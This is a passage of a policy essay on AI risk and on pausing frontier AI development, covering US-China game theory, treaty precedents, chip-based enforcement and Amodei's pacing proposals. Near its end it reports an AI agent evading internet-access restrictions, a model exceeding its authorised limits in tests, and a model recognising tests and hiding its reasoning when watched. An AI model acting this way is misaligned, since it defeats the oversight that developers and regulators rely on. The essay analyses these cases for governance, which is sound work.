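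LeCun also rejects the idea that intelligent systems naturally want power. He says the desire to dominate belongs to social species such as baboons and humans, and that orangutans lack it despite being nearly as smart as we are. Builders, in his view, would have no reason to put it into a machine. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that AI will share our instincts, but it doesn't answer MIRI, whose argument requires only a system that pursues a goal and recognises that people might get in the way.

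LeCun is optimistic about "objective-driven" AI, which would work out each answer by optimising an explicit objective that includes rules such as obeying humans. In 2024 he thought the necessary techniques would take at least a decade to develop. He told Fridman that when critics say large language models are not controllable, "they're right". Even if he is right about his own design, that is little reassurance about the agents companies sell now, which are language models with tools. His design would also need somebody to write an objective that captured what people wanted, which he admits is not simple.

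### Proving that a system is safe

Some researchers hope to do better than trial and error. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, proposes building AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

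The geofence on DARPA's helicopter suggests how this might work on a small scale. The world model would describe how the helicopter moves, the specification would define the permitted area, and the proof would show that the software keeps the helicopter inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by ambition, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation.

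Yampolskiy admires this work. He proposed formal proofs for AI in 2011, but later decided that they could get to 99.9% and never to 100%. That is not a serious objection to a programme that seeks quantitative guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of harm, because a low enough limit could keep r_t very small. His worry about how to verify the verifiers is also less serious than it sounds, because a program that checks proofs can be short enough for people to inspect closely, even when an AI has written a proof too long for anyone to read.

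Yampolskiy raises a stronger objection when he asks how anyone could "make proofs about real physical world". The guarantee covers only what is in the world model. To prove that a new protein would harm nobody, the model would have to include a great deal of human biology, much of it still unknown. To prove that an AI adviser would never manipulate its user, the model would need to describe the user's mind, and Yampolskiy notes that he can't even tell whether another person is happy or sad. Anything missing from the model could make the guarantee worthless. A capable system might even tend to choose plans that exploit these gaps, because a harmful plan can look safe where the model is wrong.

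The model can also include uncertainty, so a developer could demand a guarantee that holds under many assumptions about the world. But the more possibilities the model allows, the fewer useful actions anyone can prove safe. The programme therefore looks most promising for tasks with precise requirements. For example, a developer might keep a powerful AI isolated and release only code that comes with a proof. Yampolskiy also favours narrow systems, such as those that predict how proteins fold, and thinks they could provide most of the benefits people want from AI. Neither he nor the researchers he criticises have a method for proving that a general-purpose assistant is safe.

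### Where LeCun and Yampolskiy part ways

LeCun and Yampolskiy gave their interviews a few months apart. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compared the two men's reasoning as part of a study of almost all of Fridman's first 493 episodes. Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and premises. A third model compared their work and produced the final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement, and filled in premises that the speaker seemed to take for granted. For instance, Yampolskiy's argument depends on the premise that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs, though he never stated it.

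On existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. The researchers then looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others. On average, 40% of the roots were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were present facts and only 11% were values, although present facts made up 39% of the premises. An earlier project that had opposing experts talk for months also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes rather than morals, though it hardly changed anyone's mind.

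These results have important limits. Fridman's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be why they hold their views. The researchers did not judge whether any argument was sound. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the chains with the models' summaries instead of the original interviews. They did not check how the models classified disagreements. The low figure for values could partly reflect what speakers leave unsaid, because the models had to infer over 40% of the value judgements.

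The models identified seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy and traced them to three underlying questions. The first is whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent. The third is whether the long history of people inventing countermeasures to new technologies is evidence about a failure that nobody survives. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so they don't disagree about values here. The last two questions overlap, since Yampolskiy answers both by saying that an existential failure allows no second chance.

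Koçak and colleagues treat the other four disagreements, including the one about flawless software, as consequences of the dispute over speed, which implies that they would disappear if Yampolskiy and LeCun agreed that progress will be gradual. Yampolskiy's interview with Fridman suggests otherwise. He said that people "can definitely keep up for a while", but not indefinitely, because at some point "the cognitive gap is too big". He could therefore accept LeCun's whole timetable, starting with cat-level AI, and still expect control to fail at the end of it.

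## The case that AI development cannot be paused

If Yampolskiy is right that control will eventually fail, the obvious response is to stop building more capable AI, which is what Soares wants. The usual objection is that somebody else would build it anyway.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he does see value in delay. In September, he wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He finds today's models far more instructive, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to gain that time by pacing, which lets companies make each model safe without halting training.

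### Whoever stops may lose

According to Financial Express, OpenAI may lose its lead if it spends another six months testing a model while Google continues at full speed. Every company might prefer a slower industry, but none wants to be the only one that slows down. A law could bind all American companies at once, but countries would then face the same problem. John Strand, who owns a security company, says in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that calls for a slowdown "don't have much bite" while the United States and China both have enormous incentives to keep going.

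A country with a lead in AI can slow down for a while without falling behind. If the United States is eight months ahead and China keeps working at full speed, American companies could stop for eight months, or work at half China's pace for sixteen, before China caught up. Limits on chip sales to China could lengthen that lead, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep them. Competition is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but not necessarily against a short one. But the lead may be smaller than eight months. By some measures Chinese models are just as capable as American ones, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

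### The pause as a game

A simple game shows why two governments might race even if both would rather not. Each decides whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the United States and the second is the payoff to China.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

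If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The United States should therefore race whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the strongest version of the argument from competition because it doesn't assume that either government is foolish or wicked.

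But it leaves out the danger that makes people want a pause. Suppose each country would lose 20 in a catastrophe, and that the probability of a catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 12% if both do. Each country's expected loss is then 2 if one races (0.1 × 20) and 2.4 if both race (0.12 × 20).

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −2 | −1.4, −1.4 |

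Racing against a country that has paused now has a payoff of only 2, so the best reply to a pause is to pause. The best reply to racing is still to race, because racing yields −1.4 and pausing alone yields −2. A country that pauses alone still bears most of the danger and also loses the race. Both countries pausing and both countries racing are now stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

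Let t be Washington's estimate of the probability that China pauses. Washington's expected payoff is 3t − 2(1 − t) if it pauses and 2t − 1.4(1 − t) if it races. With these numbers, pausing is better when t is above 0.375, so Washington doesn't need to be sure that China will pause. Verification raises t. It also makes cheating less attractive, because if a cheater is caught early, its rival soon races too, and the cheater's payoff falls from 2 towards −1.4.

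These results depend on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20, pausing is the best reply to a pause only if a single racer creates more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. A government that puts that chance at 1% expects a payoff of 3.8 from racing alone, so it will race even if it fully trusts its rival to pause. The rival should then race too, even if it believes the higher figures. But if a second racer added more than five percentage points to the risk, pausing would be best even against a country that raced.

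*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a game with the same structure. If anyone builds the AI, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. Each player does best by copying the other. Grace also built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half the benefit of one player's safety work goes to the other. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety. A player's best strategy is still to put all its effort into safety, because making the rival's AI half as safe as it could be is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace says her models are flawed and sensitive to the numbers, but they show that racing isn't obviously rational, even against someone already racing.

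### Washington and Beijing

A joint pause would need the American and Chinese governments to take the danger seriously and each to believe that the other would stop. Neither condition looked close to being met in September 2026. The Korea Times reported that President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

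Amodei had asked for China's cooperation and, in the same essay, for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. He thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. But a slowdown on these terms would begin with the United States ahead and probably keep it there, so Beijing understandably regards the plan as containment. In the second table, China gets 3 from a joint pause. If China expected only 1 because the terms favoured the United States, it would do better to race alone and get 2.

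China had also set conditions before Amodei's essay appeared. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which often signals official thinking, said the United States must first prove that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

Senior Chinese AI figures again rejected a slowdown at a Hong Kong forum in December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount," according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who directs a state AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Both men still supported some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original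 design or rewrite their own goals, which overlaps with Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting and cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with innovation.

Some Chinese officials are worried about AI. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers think it expressed only the journal's own view.

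The two governments have agreed on a few smaller measures. Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that they would "do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentioned this. Bessent also wants the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of this would slow AI development, but officials who exchange reliable incident reports might come to trust each other enough to agree to more.

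Grace points out that the argument about China also works in reverse. If the United States would gladly slow down but doesn't dare because of China, China could get a slowdown by proposing one. The United States could do the same if China is the one racing reluctantly. Distrust still makes an agreement difficult.

### Software that spreads and costs that fall

An agreement between the two countries would not bind anyone else, and technology is hard to confine. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay from the automation company Mechanize, gives examples. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad and other countries built their own industries. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but its controls collapsed within five years as the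 software spread over the internet. Model weights are also software, so a thief can copy them much more easily than industrial machinery.

Some dangerous AI abilities have already spread. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that Chinese hackers have attacked Taiwanese government websites with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The essay concludes that it is too late to stop developers from building hacking tools, and that no sane leader would give up advanced defences while attacks continue.

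This is a strong argument against trying to recall today's models, but a pause is meant to prevent the training of more capable ones, which nobody could steal or download if they were never trained. If the leading developers stopped, their followers would also have fewer new methods and model outputs to copy, so some rivals would slow down even if they didn't want to.

Falling costs are a bigger problem for a long pause. Suppose better algorithms and chips halve the cost of training a model of a given ability every year. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Matching it would cost about $2.4 million after five years and $76,000 after ten. Inspectors could monitor a small number of very large data centres, but not everyone who could spend $76,000. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit on computing power each year, until it affected universities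 and ordinary businesses.

A pause would probably slow this trend, since the frontier companies do much of the research into better methods and need large computers to test them. It wouldn't stop the trend, because people can also find improvements on small machines. Falling costs are therefore a serious objection to a permanent ban that relies on limiting computing power, but a much weaker objection to a pause of two or three years.

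### Whether technology follows a fixed course

Barnett and colleagues go further and claim that people have little say in which technologies exist. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers "only delay the inevitable". Their main evidence is how often people invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies, such as metalworking and writing.

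This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely matters for long. It is weaker evidence about collective decisions, since no government was trying to stop Hall or Bell. Useful inventions don't always appear as soon as they become possible. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace writes that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas adds in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733.

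Barnett and colleagues anticipate the objection that people have restrained some technologies. Countries could give up nuclear power, they say, because coal and gas could replace it at nearly the same price. They think the real test is whether countries would give up a technology that has no substitute and gives whoever adopts it a quick, overwhelming advantage. Nuclear weapons fit that description, and many countries built them. They argue that AI fits it too, because it could eventually do every job.

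Grace would reply that an AI that kills its makers isn't valuable to them, so if the pessimists are right and decision-makers know it, they have no economic reason to build one. But companies can earn a great deal from each model before the fatal one, and nobody knows in advance which model will be fatal.

Despite its title, the Mechanize essay also concedes that for a transformative technology, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible," and claims only that we cannot give it up entirely. A pause is a delay, and Amodei thinks even a year or two could be very valuable. In *Technocalvinism*, the technology entrepreneur Luke Drago rejects the essay's "total technological determinism."

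Drago argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Mechanize also has a stake in this, since it wants to automate the whole economy. Its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

### Treaties that leak

The Free Beacon essay responds to calls for an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaty took effect with five recognised nuclear states, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. Politicians in Japan and most people in South Korea are considering it. The essay says American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread, because most US allies went without nuclear weapons, trusting the United States to defend them.

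The treaty's record is better than this suggests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb. States have undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to Verfassungsblog. Even if American guarantees were the main reason, this shows that governments can restrain a technology of enormous military value when they have something to offer in return.

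The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for an AI pause because it let the five leading nuclear states keep their weapons and required its other members to go without them. A pause would require the countries leading in AI to stop, and no stronger power exists to offer the United States and China protection in exchange.

Biological weapons are a closer precedent, because the leading powers agreed to give them up. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and a convention signed in 1972 banned developing and stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons.

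In the game's terms, the Soviet Union raced to develop biological weapons while the United States paused. The United States could tolerate this because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It might have no such protection if a rival secretly built a superintelligence, so an AI treaty would need much better verification than the biological weapons convention had.

### Technologies that people held back

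Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint works because they remember failures of arms control more readily than weapons that nobody built. His examples in Verfassungsblog include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some of his cases are less convincing. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries surely mattered too. He acknowledges that governments dropped some projects because they seemed unworkable or too expensive, but he finds that treaty commitments, public pressure or concern about risk made a real difference in a few cases.

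The 1975 Asilomar conference is the best precedent for a short pause. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared this might create dangerous microbes. Scientists paused certain experiments, met at the conference in California, and agreed on safety guidelines that prohibited the riskiest work. Research then resumed and eventually supported a large industry. The scientists were relatively few and knew each other, and they had much less money at stake than AI companies do now.

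Human cloning is a better example of lasting restraint. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Their reply is fair, because a government can more easily refuse a benefit that is decades away.

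The table compares these cases with frontier AI.

| Technology | Profit | Visibility to outsiders | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Low at first | Very little | Hardly anyone has pursued it |
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away in 1975 | Low | Uncertain in 1975 | A short pause, then research under rules |
| Biological weapons | Very little | Low | Some, but hard to control | Most states gave them up; the Soviet Union cheated |
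| Nuclear weapons | Very little | Fairly high, especially for tests | Very high | Nine states have them; most programmes ended |
| Frontier AI | Very large and immediate | High for big data centres, low for what runs in them | Probably very high | Undecided |

AI resembles nuclear weapons most in its military value, and its largest data centres are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant. But an inspector who finds a data centre can't tell from the outside whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and in that respect AI is more like biological weapons. None of the other technologies was nearly as profitable when people held it back. Maas says restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these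 conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

A treaty can do little about AI's profits or military value, but it can do more to make AI development visible, for example by letting inspectors see what the chips in a data centre are doing. In the game above, that kind of evidence could give each government the confidence to pause.

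## How a pause or slowdown would be enforced

Each government would need evidence before trusting a pause, but that evidence is hard to get because training happens inside computers, where outsiders can't observe it directly. Most enforcement plans therefore focus on compute, the chips and processing that AI models require.

### Why chips are the usual target

Very few companies can make the equipment behind advanced AI chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by three Berkeley professors, reports that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and that ASML gets the mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. One of the professors, the statistician William Fithian, told Nautilus that China has probably come closest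 to building the whole supply chain at home but still isn't close.

Governments could also intervene at later stages of production. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest AI chip designers took about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025. Packaging joins the memory to the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The four companies took only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Limits on memory and packaging would therefore mostly affect AI, while limits on logic dies would also affect products such as phones.

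Frontier training also needs a huge number of chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, in a data centre larger than Central Park. Anyone cheating on a pause or slowdown would have to divert that many chips from other work for months without anyone noticing. Fithian also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

### From sales records to inspectors

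MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how detailed the rules might be. It covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of 16 chips would take more than 2,000 years to repeat Astra's training, even if the chips were as fast as OpenAI's.

The draft limits training runs by the total number of calculations they use. Above one threshold, an international authority would monitor the run and allow only methods on an approved list. The draft would also prohibit post-training runs, in which developers improve an existing model, if they exceed a separate threshold. Without that second limit, a company could stop pretraining new models and still make its old ones much more capable.

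To enforce such rules, the authority would first have to find the chips. Manufacturers have sales records, and Fithian points out that a business has a strong reason to declare $10 million of computer equipment to the tax office, since not doing so would lose it a large deduction. Inspectors would then visit the data centres and count the chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a pause in which each country declares its compute, permits training only in audited clusters and makes its research transparent.

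The hardest step is checking what the chips are doing. One option is for inspectors to restrict the fast connections between groups of chips and check that nobody restores them. This would make large training runs impractical because they need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but a much smaller group could still answer customers' questions.

These tools aren't ready. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, told Shapira that the United States lacks the technology to confirm that China has stopped. Fithian agrees that the tools need more work, but thinks even imperfect ones could detect cheating on the scale required. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues explain that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the United States to develop the tools faster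 before it decides whether to slow AI.

Governments could also send inspectors into the laboratories. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors could walk around frontier companies and read their messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Its advocates think this could enforce fairly subtle rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research autonomously.

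Whole-Lab Inspection conflicts with protecting frontier models from spies. A Chinese inspector reading OpenAI's code would learn the methods that RAND wants laboratories to guard, and an American inspector in China could do the same. This matters less if both countries have really paused development, but the knowledge would help either one if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors also can't visit a secret laboratory, so governments would still need to track chips.

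### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a plan for a "hardwired pause", which would be built into chips. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, says a team of 26 worked on it. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models.

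When a model answers a question, the chip passes the text forwards through the model's weights and leaves them unchanged. Training also works backwards from each error, calculating how much each weight contributed to it and adjusting the weights. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for these extra steps, making it impractical to train a frontier model even with a great many such chips. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the chips could also be set to run only models that had passed safety standards.

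That second restriction matters because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. Much of the computing can go into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. A cheater could make the attempts on permitted chips and adjust the weights on a small hidden cluster. This wouldn't work if the permitted chips could run only approved weights, because the cheater could not load the adjusted model onto them.

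An extreme version of such a chip already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas with Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model permanently etched into its silicon. It needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so governments might be able to restrict both and still allow chips like this one. But the HC1 also has memory for adapters, small trained additions that change a model's behaviour, so inspectors would have to approve those too.

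Few companies want a chip tied to one model while better models keep appearing. The Berkeley professors argue that a pause would make such chips more attractive, because the best approved model would stay the best for years. They expect businesses to keep most of AI's economic benefits. They admit that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

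*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. It warns that some current inference chips could probably be repurposed for training easily. Until the new chips arrived, governments would have to register existing training chips and check that nobody trained on them. Governments would then phase out most of these chips, perhaps keeping some in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

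Krueger says governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. If there are 20 million in the world, missing 0.1% would leave 20,000 unaccounted for, which would take 20 to 30 months to repeat Astra's training. Missing 1% would leave 200,000, which could do it in two or three months. The missing chips probably wouldn't all belong to one cheater, but a government that planned ahead could hide a large share of them.

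The researchers studied only a pause that both the United States and China would want if each could confirm that the other was complying. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be getting the two governments to want a pause.

### Many sites, better algorithms and longer running times

A cheater might split training among many small sites to avoid a conspicuous data centre. If each site had only 16 chips, a run like Astra's would need about 6,250 sites. Each site could train separately for a while before sharing its results, which would reduce the traffic between them, but the cheater would still need 100,000 chips that no inspector had registered. Distributed training is therefore a good way to evade a rule about large buildings, but is much less effective against a count of chips.

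Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips a cheater needs. The table shows how many chips someone would need to repeat Astra's training in the same time, at two possible rates of algorithmic improvement, assuming the original training took 100,000 chips.

| Years into the pause | If the compute needed halves each year | If it falls by two-thirds each year |
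|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 410 |
| 10 | 98 | 2 |

At the slower rate, a cheater would need about 200 sites of 16 chips after five years, and about six such sites after ten years. At the faster rate, a single small site would be enough well before the tenth year. These figures are for matching Astra, and a cheater who wanted a decisive advantage would have to go well beyond it. A ten-year pause therefore looks doubtful unless it greatly slows the improvement of algorithms. The Berkeley professors themselves say the possible length of a pause depends on gains in training efficiency.

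*Is a pause enforceable*, which introduces the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which it cannot detect cheating. If so, how long a policy remains useful depends on how long dangerous training runs stay above that size.

People could also get more out of existing models by running them for longer. A model often does better on a difficult problem when it has more time to reason, or when many copies try different approaches. A hardwired pause would permit this and might make it much cheaper. Taalas claims that the HC1, running a small model, produces text for each user 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 chip. Extra reasoning time usually brings diminishing returns, but 74 times as many attempts could be very useful to someone searching for security flaws. Longer running would also help people look for better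 algorithms, although they couldn't test them at the largest scale without training chips.

### Why an early pause is easier to enforce

The world's compute could keep growing during a pause even if everyone obeyed the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a case in which the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. With more chips available each year, a country that secretly resumed training could advance faster. A hardwired pause would avoid much of this problem by reducing the number of chips that can train AI, but better algorithms could still have the same effect.

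Pausing at a higher level of capability also makes cheating quicker. *AI breakout time* argues that models already help researchers build their successors, so the last steps towards a dangerous system will be faster than the earlier ones. Inspectors would then have less time to discover a violation and respond. On this reasoning, a pause that began at the level of top human experts would be much more fragile than one that began today.

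*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare early and late pauses. A pause carries some risk because people continue to use existing AI models, but it can reduce the risk later. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to the total hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and a pause that begins after about month 13 increases the total hazard. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of development, a burst of rapid progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

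### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

In September, Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

The first step is to place independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with access much like an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments, including during training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any slowdown.

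The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of AI progress. Amodei says some useful coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts how rivals can agree to hold back products. He also wants companies to start setting voluntary standards without waiting for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

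The third is to seek agreement with China and other authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance. The White House took a small step in September by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A binding treaty is much further away. Harris calls it a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after a rogue AI causes a disaster.

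Recent estimates suggest that American companies could slow down for longer than their lead implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it would have less and less to copy. These estimates strengthen the case for a short slowdown by the United States alone.

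In November, Amodei added five principles for a law covering only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives most of the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
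3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth principle would slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 180 days. With a 60 to 90 day wait, each model could help build the next for only 90 to 120 days. The company's older models could keep working on the successor during the wait, so the rule would slow the cycle without stopping it. Amodei wants people to use the wait to study the new model.

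Inspectors would need detailed records to enforce this wait. They could check which model wrote a piece of code, but the exemption for safety work would be harder to police. A better way of testing a model for deception, for example, might also show researchers how to make it more capable. So inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work as well as who or what did it.

The fifth principle has a different problem. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, set by an agency, to caps on compute. Capability is closer to what people worry about, since an efficient model can be dangerous without using much compute. But an inspector can count chips, while the writer Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier of AI. Safety tests are also becoming less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra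 could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

Enforcing OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may exceed people would depend even more on measuring capability. Regulators would need a way to compare models with people across many kinds of work, and agreement on what evidence would justify raising the limit.

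A simpler rule would be easier to check. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, lists a temporary halt to capability improvements as the first of four options. Governments could enforce the halt by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, and an auditor could compare a company's chips with the work its customers had paid for. The AI Futures Project sees the halt as a stopgap until governments have rules that allow training to resume.

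### The pauses of 2026

Companies have already tried several kinds of pause that no law required. In August, OpenAI halted its biggest training run after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. It stopped more of its work in September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests.

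Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027 and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period. Diario TI reports that he describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

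| Measure | Length | Trigger | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts its biggest training run | A few weeks | Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI halts other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date given at the start | An agent evaded internet restrictions | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | Anyone can see that it isn't on sale, but only insiders can see whether staff use it |
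| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei; time for security and alignment work | Embedded evaluators, if they can see every large training job |
| Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of research on their successors | 14 days after training | A first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement | Embedded evaluators, if they can see which models researchers use |

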